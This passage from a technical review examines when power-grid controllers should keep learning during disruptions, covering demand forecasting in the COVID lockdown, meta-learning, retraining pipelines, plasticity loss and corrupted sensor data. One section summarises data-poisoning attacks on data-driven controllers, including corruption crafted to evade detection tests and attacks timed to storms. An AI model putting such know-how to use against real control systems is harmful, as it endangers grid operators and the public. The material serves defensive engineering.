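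The team ran several versions of the filter. The static version assumes that the coefficients never change, so its uncertainty shrinks like the gain in recursive least squares. In the one-coefficient case, eight years of daily readings would reduce η to about 1/3000. The dynamic version adds a little uncertainty each day, which keeps η from shrinking to zero. Two other versions add a large amount of uncertainty on the first day of the lockdown. In the one-coefficient case, η would jump to about 1/2 and then, if the filter added no more uncertainty, fall to 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

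Another approach, fine-tuning, adjusted the coefficients inside the curves as well. Each day it started from the historical model and took 50 to 100 small steps toward a better fit to the recent data. Because Italy had locked down a week earlier, the team also fine-tuned a similar model on Italian demand, scaled the resulting changes to the size of French consumption, and added them to the French model. Finally, they combined the forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently improved the combined forecast.

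The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand. Dashes mark methods that had no separate role before the lockdown.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model without updating | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Static filter | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Dynamic filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Static filter, told of the break | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
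| Dynamic filter, told of the break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Italian changes only | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Italian changes, then French fine-tuning | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| Weighted combination | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

In the first month, the dynamic filter with a break reduced the average error from 4.83 to 2.73 percent, still about twice the error on ordinary days. Specifying when the break occurred mattered more than the choice between the static and dynamic versions. It turned the static filter from almost useless into nearly the best single method. The dynamic filter was also slightly better than the fixed model before the lockdown, so continuous adaptation did not visibly reduce accuracy in ordinary months.

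The Italian data helped most at the start. Over the first two days, the root-mean-square error was 1,984 megawatts with the Italian changes, 2,674 with the best filter and 3,005 with the fixed model. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the later period using the Italian changes made the forecast almost twice as bad as not adapting it. Adding a forecast that treated every day as a Saturday also cut the combination's first-month error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent. That forecast was poor by itself, but it helped because it underestimated demand while the others overestimated it.

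The researchers tested the methods on past data and set the date of the break themselves. They also used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so every method would probably have done somewhat worse in real use.

### From weeks to minutes

*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (Ruan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the pandemic's effect on the power sector as large-scale, long-term and intense. A cascade can be as intense, but it may be over in minutes. This difference in duration matters less than it seems, because the formula measures lag in updates, not hours. Each French model received 31 readings in the first month, and a controller that updated every five seconds would receive as many in under three minutes. It is therefore reasonable to expect a learner with a few dozen good readings after a single sudden change to do better than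 a fixed model, and better still if it also receives a signal that the change has happened.

The lockdown provides much less evidence about the other conditions in a cascade. French demand changed abruptly once and then moved gradually, whereas a cascade can change the grid again before the controller has learned the previous change. The demand data were reliable throughout, and everyone knew when the lockdown had started. EDF's forecasts didn't affect how much electricity people used at home, but a controller's commands alter the readings from which it learns. Experts also had time to correct poor forecasts by hand, as they did in the first weeks.

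### Preparing a controller to adapt in an emergency

Researchers who want a grid controller to adapt during an emergency usually do most of its training beforehand. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it needs only a small adjustment to handle a new one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, applied this to faults that stall air-conditioner motors, which then hold the voltage down for several seconds. Their controller can disconnect up to 20 percent of the load at each of 46 points every 0.1 seconds. It receives the usual grid readings and a short list of numbers that describes current conditions. A day ahead, the computer trains the weights of the controller's neural network on four levels of generation and demand and 18 possible faults. Between five minutes and an hour ahead, it keeps the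 weights fixed and searches only for the list of numbers that works best in a simulation of the expected grid, which takes far less data than retraining the network.

The team tested the method on a standard 300-bus model in 36 combinations of grid conditions, some outside the training range. They report that it performed better than both a reinforcement-learning policy without the adjustment and a conventional method that solves a new optimization problem as it runs. The training and tests used 1,152 processor cores. The controller doesn't learn during the event, because its weights and list of numbers stay fixed, but its network has a memory that a simulator must carry. The adjustment fits the policy to the afternoon's demand and finishes before anyone knows where the fault will be, so a cascade that disconnects several lines could leave a grid that the policy wasn't fitted to.

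Learning after the damage is more realistic when the task is to restore supply. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026) simulated a local network that a disaster had cut off from the main grid. A battery, a small fuel-burning generator, solar panels and a wind turbine had to supply 15 critical loads, such as hospitals, over six hours, with a decision every five minutes. The agent trained on 32 versions of the task with different demands and then faced new ones. After each training task, the method moved the starting policy part of the way toward the policy that had worked best. From that starting point, the agent needed two to four episodes of practice on a new task, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

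Averaged over 15 scenarios, customers went without power for 135 minutes under the adapted policy and 185 minutes under the conventional optimizer. The adapted policy restored 96 percent of the load, compared with 82 percent for the optimizer. A simpler approach, which started each new task with the final policy from an earlier one, restored 68 percent. On three of the six tasks for which the team lists starting scores, this approach began far worse than an untrained policy. The meta-trained policy also began worse than an untrained one on one of the six.

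An episode in these results is a complete restoration, so even two episodes cover 12 hours of simulated time. The agent practises in a model of the damaged network and can't gather that much experience from the outage itself. Training took about 25 minutes per task on the smaller network and 30 on a larger one, and ul Abdeen and colleagues note that operators don't have time to retrain policies during a crisis. Their simulations keep the network's layout and demand constant, which excludes further line trips.

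Training beforehand can provide some of the benefit of adapting during a disruption. The same team trained policies on forecasts of wind and solar output that contained realistic errors. When the forecast error rose from zero to 25 percent, the optimizer's score fell from 19.98 to 12.86, while the score of policies trained at the matching error level fell only from 18.95 to 16.64. These policies had learned in training to rely less on forecasts, so they needed no updates during the event. A fair test of online learning should therefore compare it with a frozen policy trained on varied and damaged conditions, as well as with one trained only on normal days.

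A controller can cause problems while it is still adapting. *Stochastic Dynamic Power Dispatch with High Generalization and Few-Shot Adaption* (2024) trained an agent on a year of records from a real grid. When a generator suddenly started or stopped, the balancing unit, which is the generator that absorbs any mismatch between supply and demand, went past its limits while the agent was adapting. The agent found a workable policy after further exploration. This is harmless in a simulation, but on a live grid the protection system might disconnect the overloaded generator before the agent finished learning. Unprepared agents may also wear out equipment. In a battery-control experiment in *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026), a prepared agent ran about 15 distinct charging cycles in its first 30 updates, while an agent that started from random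 weights ran about 50 unstructured ones.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a way to judge in advance whether a learning agent can adapt quickly enough to a change. One network summarises current conditions as a list of numbers, and another forecasts that list a short time ahead. The distance between the two lists, A, measures the change to which the agent must adapt. The agent's capacity, C, is the largest change it can usually recover from within a set time, as estimated from training runs. When A/C exceeds 1, the system allows only actions with a lower predicted risk and replaces the agent's choice if its predicted risk is too high.

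In simulated motorway driving, this method reduced safety violations mainly in the short periods after traffic conditions changed. The conditions had an even chance of changing at every step, so each lasted two steps on average. That is too short for an agent to learn much, so the experiment probably tested well-timed caution more than adaptation. The method also relies on predicting the change. It might suit a forecast storm, but it could not predict an unexpected line trip.

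### Cascade clocks and learning clocks

The phases of a cascade run at very different speeds. After a line trips, voltages, frequency and flows swing for a few seconds to a few minutes. *Fast-timescale Line Failure Control in Power Systems* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2020) treats overloads in this phase as tolerable because they end before a line can overheat. In the paper's model, a line that is still overloaded once the flows settle heats up and trips, and the cycle starts again. When a control centre reschedules generation, the change takes effect between five minutes and more than an hour after the disturbance.

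The cycles may also speed up. In *Optimal adaptive control of cascading power grid failures*, Bienstock (2010) estimates that successive outages were about an hour apart at the start of the 2003 North American blackout, and describes a catastrophic cascade as one that accelerates until the grid collapses. A learning controller may therefore have most of its time to learn before the worst of the event.

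The table gives the average number of updates that fit into three periods, for an event that starts at a random point in the schedule.

| Update interval | 3 minutes of swings | 1 hour between outages | 4-hour event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1,800 | 36,000 | 144,000 |
| 5 minutes | 0.6 | 12 | 48 |
| 1 hour | 0.05 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 day | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

A controller that updates every five minutes with η = 0.05 takes 3 hours and 45 minutes to learn 90 percent of a sudden change, so it would behave much like a frozen policy for the early part of a four-hour event. With η = 0.5 it takes 20 minutes, which is well under the time between the early outages of 2003 but perhaps longer than the time between the later ones.

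The update interval also determines how detailed the grid model must be. Many cascade simulators skip the swings after each outage and calculate only the settled flows. That is adequate for a controller that updates hourly if its data contain few readings from the swings. A controller that updates every 0.1 seconds would do much of its learning during the swings, so a simulator that skips them would give it the wrong data.

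Bienstock models a line's tendency to fail with a running average of its flow, which moves a fraction α of the way toward the latest flow in each round of the cascade. This is the learning rule above with α in place of η. A simulator that includes both the learning rule and the running average has two lags to track. The controller's estimate has to catch up with the new grid before the line's running average reaches the point of failure.

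Bienstock's solution adapts only once, immediately after the first outage, while there is still time. A computer calculates rules for how much demand each location should shed for a given overload in each later round, and the locations then apply those rules without further computation. The rules can differ between rounds, so the policy is nonstationary even though nothing learns after the first step. A simulator can reproduce the policy with a stored schedule if it recalculates the schedule for each initial outage.

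### Modelling a retraining pipeline

The earlier example treated each retraining as instantaneous. A real update has several stages, and the simulator needs to track the time each one takes.

A simulation first has to model what triggers an update. A timetable is enough for scheduled updates, but if updates start when performance falls, the simulation needs the same running measure of performance that the real system uses, including its delay. Bad readings can set off this trigger or suppress it. For example, if a link fails and a normal voltage reading keeps repeating, measured performance may look fine while the real voltage falls.

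The data window determines how much of the event the new model learns. At 14:30, a window covering the last 24 hours holds 288 five-minute readings, of which only about six come from after the line tripped at 14:02. A one-hour window holds 12 readings, so half come from the event. Averaging N readings equally produces the same noise as the earlier rule with η = 2/(N + 1), so a window of 39 readings is as steady as η = 0.05 and a window of three is as noisy as η = 0.5. Unlike the rule, a window gives each reading its full weight until that reading drops out. Ten readings after a jump, the average over a 39-reading window has yet to reflect 74 percent of the jump, compared with 60 percent for the rule with η = 0.05.

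Late labels can delay learning further. Suppose a demand forecaster predicts three hours ahead. At 14:30, the newest forecast it can check is the one it made at 11:30. The first training example with inputs from after the line trip won't be complete until about 17:02. Until then, any example that includes the trip pairs inputs from a normal morning with demand from a damaged grid. A forecaster retrained on these examples may learn to predict low afternoon demand after ordinary mornings. The simulator can avoid training on labels that would not yet be available by storing when each label became available, as well as the time it refers to.

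The grid keeps changing while the controller is retrained. Suppose training starts at 14:30 and takes 25 minutes, as it does for the smaller network in ul Abdeen and colleagues. If testing takes another ten, the new version enters service at 15:05, trained on data from 28 minutes of the event. If a second line trips at 15:00, the new version has been trained for the grid as it was before that trip. The simulator should therefore copy the data when training starts, run the old version until 15:05 and then switch.

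A validation gate is a test that a new version of the controller must pass before it enters service. During a disruption, a test on archived normal days may wrongly reject a version for fitting the damaged grid. A test on the afternoon's readings may wrongly accept a version that has fitted the dead link's repeated values, because the test data contain the same values. A simulator that assumes every new version passes will overstate how fast the controller changes and miss cases in which the gate keeps an outdated policy in service. The simulator should run the actual test on the data that would have been available at the time.

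The simulation should also model how new versions are deployed and rolled back. A utility may install a new version at a few substations first, so different policies run side by side. If the controller is a neural network with memory, the simulation has to specify whether the new version inherits the old one's memory or starts blank. Rolling back to the previous version restores its parameters but doesn't undo commands already issued. Bad readings also stay in the stored data unless someone removes them, so the next retraining may reproduce the fault. The previous version was also trained on a grid that may have changed since.

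### Forgetting normal operation

A controller that adapts to an emergency can perform badly once the grid recovers. Suppose the voltage controller updates every five minutes with η = 0.05 from 14:00 to 18:00. After 48 updates, its estimate of the generator's influence has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.53. When the line returns at 18:00, the true value goes back to 0.8, but the controller is still using the lower estimate, so its commands are about 50 percent too large. Ten updates later, the estimate has risen only to about 0.64. A simulation should therefore continue past the repair until the controller has relearned the normal grid or clearly failed to do so.

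A neural network can forget more than this, because the same weights determine its response to many situations. Training on an afternoon of emergency data can change how it responds to a quiet morning, even if the data includes no quiet mornings. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, describes the conflict between keeping old knowledge and absorbing new information as the stability–plasticity dilemma. Keeping some normal data in every training set reduces forgetting but slows adaptation, as a longer window does. An operator could also restore the snapshot from before the event once the grid is back to normal, but this would discard anything useful the controller had learned since then.

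In some settings, forgetting and erratic updates appear to be a bigger problem than slow learning. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested agents in a simulated set of rooms where the environment sometimes replaced their actions, and in simulated robots whose mass kept changing. It compared methods that add plasticity with methods that preserve stability, and attributed most of the decline in performance to instability. Both environments changed continuously, so the result applies more directly to a grid's daily and seasonal drift than to a line trip.

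### Losing the ability to learn

Networks that train for a long time on changing data can also become slower to learn anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a definition that an engineer could apply directly. Take a copy of the learner, measure its loss L on a set of test examples, train it on those examples for T steps, and measure the loss again:

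plasticity = (L before − L after) / L before

Plasticity is the fraction by which T training steps reduce a learner's loss. If the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the plasticity is 0.75. If the same learner only reduces the loss from 0.40 to 0.30 two years later, its plasticity has fallen to 0.25. For a controller that might face a four-hour event, T should be the number of training steps it could complete in four hours. The copy of the controller used to measure plasticity needs the optimizer variables as well as the weights.

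The learning rule at the start of this section can't lose plasticity, because η is constant. The static filter in the French study lost its ability to adapt because its uncertainty kept shrinking, and declaring a break restored that ability. Deep networks lose plasticity for less obvious reasons. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to shrinking gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. It proposes a remedy for agents that learn from stored experience and reports better learning in several simulated tasks, including control of a humanoid body.

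How much plasticity, or ability to keep learning, a network loses depends on how abruptly its environment changes. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier research relied mostly on abrupt switches between tasks, and finds that networks can keep their plasticity when the change is gradual. It also finds that blending one task into the next reduces the loss from an otherwise abrupt switch. A grid operator can't make a line trip gradual, but could mix simulated outages into the controller's routine training beforehand.

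If a network loses plasticity gradually over long training, four hours of updates are unlikely to exhaust it, and years of earlier service are a more plausible cause. A simulation that gives every controller a newly trained network may therefore overestimate how quickly an old one would adapt. Running the plasticity test on the learner state that is in service would reveal the difference.

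## Learning from corrupted sensor data

The updates that let a controller adapt to a damaged grid also let bad sensor readings change its policy. A controller with a frozen policy and no memory issues wrong commands only while its readings are wrong. Those commands may trip a line or drain a battery, and the damage remains, but the controller responds correctly to the first good reading. If the controller is learning, the bad readings may have changed its policy by then, so it can keep making mistakes after the sensors recover.

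Suppose the voltage meter in the earlier example sticks on a normal day, when the generator's true influence on the district is 0.8. Every five minutes the controller issues a command, measures no change in voltage and records an influence of zero. With an adaptation rate of η = 0.05, twenty readings lower its estimate of the influence to 0.29. When the meter recovers, the first command is 2.8 times as large as it should be. The next four also overshoot by enough to make the swings grow, so a shortfall of 0.01 becomes an excess of about 0.05 before the swings start to shrink. A rule frozen at 0.8 would have removed the shortfall with one command.

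An ordinary controller's running total can also carry an error over, but an engineer can find and reset that total. A learned error may be harder to remove because it can be spread over thousands of weights.

### Observations, rewards and labels

A bad sensor reading can corrupt the observation a policy acts on, the reward for its action, or the label a forecaster learns to match, and it often corrupts more than one. The State Grid voltage controller, for example, bases its reward on whether each voltage lies between 0.95 and 1.05. If a meter sticks at 0.98, every action gets the full reward for that location, even one that lowers the real voltage to 0.90. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did. If the meter sticks at 0.94, the agent may abandon actions that were working.

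| Fault | What the data system may record | Error that training can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck meter | The last value, repeated | Commands appear to have no effect |
| Missing telemetry | Zero, the last value, a typical value or nothing | Depends on how the software fills the gap |
| Saturated sensor | The highest value the sensor can report | Severe overloads look like moderate ones |
| Disconnected customers | Low demand | The forecaster predicts too little demand |

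When telemetry (measurements sent from remote equipment) goes missing, the harm depends on how the software handles the gap. If it fills in a zero, the data appear to show an outage. If it fills in an average of recent afternoons, the data show an ordinary day instead of the emergency. Deleting the incomplete records avoids false values, but the remaining data come mostly from places that kept their communications and were perhaps less affected.

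A sensor that saturates is accurate until the true value exceeds its maximum reading. Suppose a meter on a line can report at most 1,200 amperes, and an agent's command raises the current from 1,250 to 1,500. The meter reads 1,200 before and after, so the agent receives no penalty for making a dangerous overload worse. Testing the agent on archived normal days would not reveal the problem, because the current never reached the limit on those days.

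Disconnecting customers can corrupt a training label even when every sensor works. Suppose a district would use 100 megawatts one afternoon, but a line trip disconnects customers who account for 40 of them. The meter correctly measures 60 megawatts delivered. A forecasting model that treats this figure as demand learns to predict 60 megawatts for similar afternoons, and the dispatch program may then schedule too little generation for when those customers are reconnected. Checking the meter would not reveal the problem, so the training data need a separate record of who was disconnected. Even with that record, the 40 megawatts of unserved demand are an estimate.

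### How long a learned error lasts

The averaging update from the previous section makes the persistence of an error easy to calculate. Suppose every reading during a fault is wrong by the same amount b. After n bad updates, the estimate is wrong by

b[1 − (1 − η)ⁿ]

and each good update then multiplies this error by 1 − η. The table compares two adaptation rates for a fault that lasts 20 updates.

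| | η = 0.05 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error after 1 bad update | 0.05b | 0.5b |
| Error after 20 bad updates | 0.64b | almost b |
| Good updates needed to remove half of it | 14 | 1 |
| Sum of errors during the fault | 7.8b | 19b |
| Sum of errors after the fault | 12.2b | 1b |

The sums in each column add up to 20b, or one b for each bad reading. A bad reading adds ηb to the error, and later updates shrink this to (1 − η)ηb, (1 − η)²ηb and so on. This series adds up to b for any η, so the adaptation rate affects when the error occurs and how large it becomes, but not its total.

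The safer rate therefore depends on the event. If damage starts only when the error exceeds 0.7b, the slow learner never reaches that level in this example, while the fast learner passes it at the second bad update. The slow rate is also safer if harm grows with the square of the error, which totals 7.5b² for the slow learner and 18.7b² for the fast one. But 61 percent of the slow learner's error comes after the sensor has recovered, when the utility may be reconnecting customers. A longer fault also removes much of the slow rate's protection. After 60 bad updates, the slow learner has learned 95 percent of b, and it still needs 14 good updates to lose half of that error.

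Retraining on a window of recent data can preserve an error for longer. With a window of 39 readings, which is as steady as η = 0.05, twenty bad readings shift the average by 51 percent of b. The next 19 good readings don't reduce the error, because each one replaces an older good reading, and the last bad reading leaves only after 39 good ones. A model trained in the meantime stays in use until it is replaced. On the Jiangsu schedule of two updates a week, it could still be in use three or four days after a fault that lasted under two hours.

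A neural network may keep an error it learned from corrupted data even after it starts receiving good data. If an agent learned from a saturated meter's readings that severe overloads are harmless, it needs accurate data about severe overloads to correct the error. Months of ordinary operation may include no severe overloads, so the error can remain until the next emergency.

### Corrupted records before deployment

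The most exact results on corrupted training data come from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data from which a system learns. Attackers look for the most harmful change, so these results indicate how much harm an error can do, and an accidental fault of the same size would usually do less. Much of this work concerns data-driven control, in which an engineer applies test commands to a system, records its responses, and computes a controller from the record without first building a model of the system.

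Corruption is offline if it enters the record before the controller goes into service. Each batch retraining puts a new version into service, so corruption that enters the record at 14:10 is offline for the model that enters service at 15:05, even though the disruption is still going on.

Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved that a corrupted record can make every controller designed from it fail. The corruption makes every eigenvalue, or growth factor, of the controlled system appear shifted by the same amount δ. An engineer who trusts the record chooses a controller that puts all the apparent factors between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide, so a shift of 2 or more puts every true factor outside it. The proof also covers complex eigenvalues. The attacker doesn't need to know the system's equations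 or the engineer's design method.

The team tested this on a standard simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs. The record was 15 steps long, and the shift was exactly 2. The design program found a controller that appeared stable, but on the true system all the eigenvalues were unstable and the state grew exponentially. Adding random measurement errors of up to 0.05 did not change the outcome. For shifts smaller than 2, the team proved only that some controllers designed from the record would work, so the one an engineer chooses could still fail.

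The proof assumes a linear system whose behaviour never changes, sensors for every state variable, accurate records of the commands, and test commands varied enough to reveal the whole system. In the simulation by Digge and colleagues, the false readings also moved far from the true ones within a few steps. The reactor's equations imply that the fastest-growing part of the false record grows nearly a thousandfold in 15 steps, compared with about twentyfold for the real reactor. An operator who knew roughly what values the reactor could reach would probably notice, although Digge and colleagues argue that the corruption is hard to detect because the false record is consistent with a real linear system. The result is still a warning about automatic retraining, because a program that checks only whether the data are consistent with one another would accept this record.

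Smaller changes can be enough when the attacker knows how the engineer designs the controller. In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) studied a benchmark model of a flexible mechanical transmission. They changed the recorded inputs and outputs by up to a set percentage of each signal's overall size, then used the 512 readings to tune a six-parameter controller. The table gives the share of 512 simulations that ended in an unstable system when the test commands were random and therefore informative.

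| Change to outputs | Inputs unchanged | Inputs changed by 10% | Inputs changed by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.7% | 0% | 34.4% | 54.7% |
| 5.0% | 0.2% | 74.6% | 84.2% |
| 5.7% | 0% | 75.2% | 88.9% |

Random errors of 20 percent in the inputs did little harm, so the pattern of the errors mattered far more than their size. Changing the outputs alone almost never caused instability. Informative test commands did not protect the controller. With a simple pulse instead, Russo and Proutiere found an unstable share of 1.6 percent under the largest changes, but 47 percent when the inputs changed by 20 percent and the outputs by only 1 percent. The attack was designed to worsen the controller's performance, not to cause instability directly, which may explain the uneven results.

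The inputs in these records are the controller's own commands, and engineers may check them less carefully than sensor readings because they seem certain. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) gives a simple example of incorrect command records. A system responds to random commands with a strength of 0.5, but the recorded commands are unrelated to the ones it received. As data accumulate, the estimate of that strength approaches zero. A clock fault that pairs each random command with the wrong result could accidentally have the same effect. This particular error is easy to detect. A test of whether the commands explain the responses gave a score of 0.15 on 1,000 corrupted readings and a score of 233 on clean ones.

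Other errors show up in the residuals, the gaps between a fitted model's predictions and the readings. Russo shows that corruption unrelated to the system's natural noise tends to enlarge the residuals, and suggests checking whether successive residuals are correlated. But he also computed corruption that kept each monitored statistic within a set limit. When that limit was 5 percent, the average error in the estimated dynamics was about 2, which would be the full width of the stable range for a system with a single state variable. An analysis of outliers found nothing unusual. Passing such tests makes a crude fault unlikely but doesn't establish that the data are sound.

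All three studies used linear systems, so their percentages don't transfer to a neural network that controls a grid. But the same failure can occur in any retraining program that fits a policy to recorded data and tests it on the same data. If the data matches a different system from the real one, fitting it more closely can make the controller worse.

### Corruption during operation

*Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tests a controller that uses stored records of a system's behaviour to plan ahead, and the system's last six inputs and outputs to determine its current condition. The attacks altered live readings and left the stored data clean. On a simulated quadrotor drone, worst-case errors in the live readings caused more than ten times as much tracking error as random errors did. A simpler system of two masses on springs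 was less sensitive. The attacker in these tests knew all the controller's settings.

The controller learns nothing from the false readings, although the title calls this poisoning. A false reading leaves the controller's memory after six steps, or about a quarter of a second for the quadrotor, and the controller keeps a plan for at most ten steps. The aircraft may be far off course by then, but its policy is unchanged. If the controller also added each live reading to its stored data, the same attack could affect its plans long afterwards. A simulation therefore has to specify whether live readings enter the stored data and how long they stay there.

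### Protecting the learner

A controller can reject readings that differ too much from what it expects, but it may then also reject accurate readings of a real change. Suppose it estimates a generator's influence at 0.8, its measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1, and it discards anything more than three standard deviations from its estimate. It would discard the zeros that a stuck meter produces. But if a cascade lowers the true influence to 0.2, it would also discard all but about one accurate measurement in 740. In a four-hour event with 48 updates, the chance that it accepts even one accurate measurement is about 6 percent. The filter works worst when the grid has changed most. A measurement near zero could come from a broken meter or a real loss of influence, and a second sensor with its own power supply and communications would help to tell which.

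Pausing updates when the data look suspect limits how much error the controller can learn, but it preserves any error already learned. If an alarm goes off after three bad updates, a controller with η = 0.05 has learned 14 percent of b, and one with η = 0.5 has learned 88 percent. During the pause, the controller can't use good readings to correct this error. An operator should therefore also roll back to a snapshot from before the fault and clean the stored data, which requires an estimate of when the fault began. False alarms are likely in an emergency, because accurate readings are unusual then too.

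With robust estimation, the controller keeps learning, but a minority of bad readings can't move its estimates very far. A simple example is the median, the middle value of a set. If 19 readings in a window of 39 are badly wrong in the same direction, the median is still a good reading, while the mean has shifted by almost half of b. If a 20th reading is also bad, the median is a bad reading too. For the same reason, the median responds slowly to real changes. After a sudden one, it stays near the old value until the 20th new reading, which takes 100 minutes at five-minute intervals.

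More elaborate methods have similar limits. Russo reviews techniques that recover a linear model when the corruption doesn't depend on the data. If an attacker adapts the corruption to the data, recovery is possible only under strict conditions. Most of the techniques also don't apply directly to control, where each reading depends on earlier ones. Showkatbakhsh, Tabuada and Diggavi's method can learn a model good enough to stabilise the original system, but it needs a known limit on the number of corrupted sensors. Chekan and Langbort studied a controller that learns online, and compensated for corruption by widening the range of models it treats as plausible. A wider range is more likely to include the true system but makes the controller less certain which command is right. In a disruption, the hardest requirement to meet may be a reliable limit on the number of failed sensors, because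 one communications fault can cut off a whole substation.

### Better estimates in front of a frozen policy

An operator can also leave the policy frozen and improve its inputs. Data assimilation, which weather forecasters use, combines a model's prediction of the current state with new measurements, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, tested this on a simulated grid with 36 substations, 59 lines and one large storage device. Within each comparison, the only difference was whether the controller received an uncorrected forecast of demand at each location, an estimate corrected with noisy measurements, or the true demand.

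The first test used a fixed rule that adjusted five generators to match the total demand it was given. The correction reduced the typical error for each load from 7.1 to 5.7 megawatts. The average time before the simulated grid failed rose by 69 percent, from 4.6 to 7.8 days. It was 8.8 days when the rule received the true demand. These times varied widely among the 15 scenarios, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

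The team then trained five reinforcement-learning policies on true demand and froze them. With ordinary variations in demand, every run lasted the full 3,000 steps, or a little over ten days, and the correction raised the average score by 3.2 percent. In a harder test, the team made the swings in overall demand 40 percent larger than in training.

| Information given to the frozen policy | Average score | Runs that lasted the full time |
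|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecast | 2,473 | 45 of 50 |
| Corrected estimate | 2,751 | 48 of 50 |
| True demand | 2,809 | 49 of 50 |

The correction raised the score by 11.2 percent and provided about 83 percent of the benefit of knowing the true demand. The 50 runs share ten demand scenarios, and the correction improved the average score in nine of them. This is good evidence that a frozen policy can work in conditions outside its training if its inputs are accurate enough. But accurate inputs don't make up for a poor policy. In a related test with simple rules, the grid survived for 2,106 steps on average under a rule that used the true demand, and for 3,000 steps every time under a rule that also managed the level of the storage device.

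The study doesn't cover the faults described earlier in this section. Its measurement errors were random and averaged zero, every load had a measurement at every step, and the controller always received the true output of wind and solar generators. Hu and colleagues didn't test stuck or missing sensors or compare the frozen policies with any that kept learning. Their grid model also left out voltage, so it couldn't simulate a voltage collapse.

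Each estimate in a correction step starts from the previous one, so some of the bias caused by a stuck meter would remain after the meter recovered. A standard linear filter with the study's noise settings would remove about 26 percent of the remaining bias at each step, so half would be gone within three steps, or 15 minutes. That is much shorter than the 70 minutes the slow learner above takes with the same update interval, but a saved run still has to include the filter's estimate.

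### Faults that come with the event

The simplest way to simulate sensor faults is to give every sensor the same small chance of failing at each step. This probably understates the danger, because the events that change a grid also corrupt its sensor readings. A storm that brings down a line may cut the power to a substation's communications, and overloads push meters past the top of their range. The controller therefore receives bad readings when the grid has just changed and it has the most to learn.

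A yearly average can hide a high rate of bad readings during disruptions. Suppose disruptions take up 1 percent of the year, and 40 percent of readings are bad during a disruption but only 0.6 percent at other times. The yearly average is about 1 percent. Suppose also that a line trip has lowered a generator's influence to 0.5 and each bad reading registers as zero. If a simulation uses the yearly average, the learner's estimate is about 0.495, which is harmless. With 40 percent bad readings, the estimate averages 0.30 and a typical command is about 67 percent too large. If more than half the readings are bad, the average estimate falls below half the true value, and a controller that used it would turn each deviation into a larger one in the opposite direction.

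To reproduce this link, a simulator can treat each sensor's condition as part of the physical state. In the earlier notation, the sensor error e then depends on x and its history. The modeller connects every sensor to the power supply, communication route and clock it needs. When a simulated line trip cuts off a substation, its sensors run on batteries for a set time and then stop together. A meter saturates whenever the simulated current exceeds its range, without a random draw. When readings stop, the simulator should fill the gap as the real data system would. Demand records should show the power delivered rather than the power customers wanted. Delayed readings need an arrival time, as late labels do.

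Sensors and the grid also recover at different times. If a meter returns before the line, the learner has accurate data from the damaged grid and can correct its estimate. If the line returns first, the learner misses the change and keeps acting on the damaged grid's values or on whatever it learned from the faulty data. The simulation should include both orders of recovery and a range of delays, with some sensor faults long enough to fill more than half the training window.

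A controller's commands can affect which sensors fail, so a fixed list of faults isn't enough for comparing a learner with a frozen policy. If a learner's oversized command trips another line, the trip may cut off a second substation, and the learner will then train on more bad data. A fair comparison gives both runs the same storm, battery lives and random draws, but lets the faults differ where the grid states differ. A second pair of runs, both with the same list of faults, would show how much of the gap between the learner and the frozen policy comes from the extra sensor failures.

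Deliberate attacks need separate runs from accidental faults. An attacker could wait for a storm and choose the sensors that matter most, so drawing attacks from the same distribution as accidental faults would make them look rarer and milder than they might be.

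## Adaptation that destabilizes a single control loop

An adaptive controller can become unstable even when every sensor works. This happens when the real system responds in ways the designers left out of their model, and the controller keeps adjusting as though the model were complete. Simulations in the early 1980s made the problem famous among control engineers and started a long argument about how serious it was. A fatal aircraft accident in 1967 had already involved an adaptive controller, a faulty piece of equipment and control surfaces that could not move fast enough.

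### Fast dynamics that the model omits

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive algorithms would keep a loop stable even when the parameters of the controlled process were unknown. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what those proofs assumed. They require the designer to know an upper limit on the order of the process, which is the number of stored quantities, such as speeds or temperatures, that make up its state. The designer must also know its relative degree, which determines how far its output lags behind very fast inputs. For the simplest algorithm, these assumptions ensure that the controlled loop never lags behind a rhythmic input by more than a quarter of a cycle.

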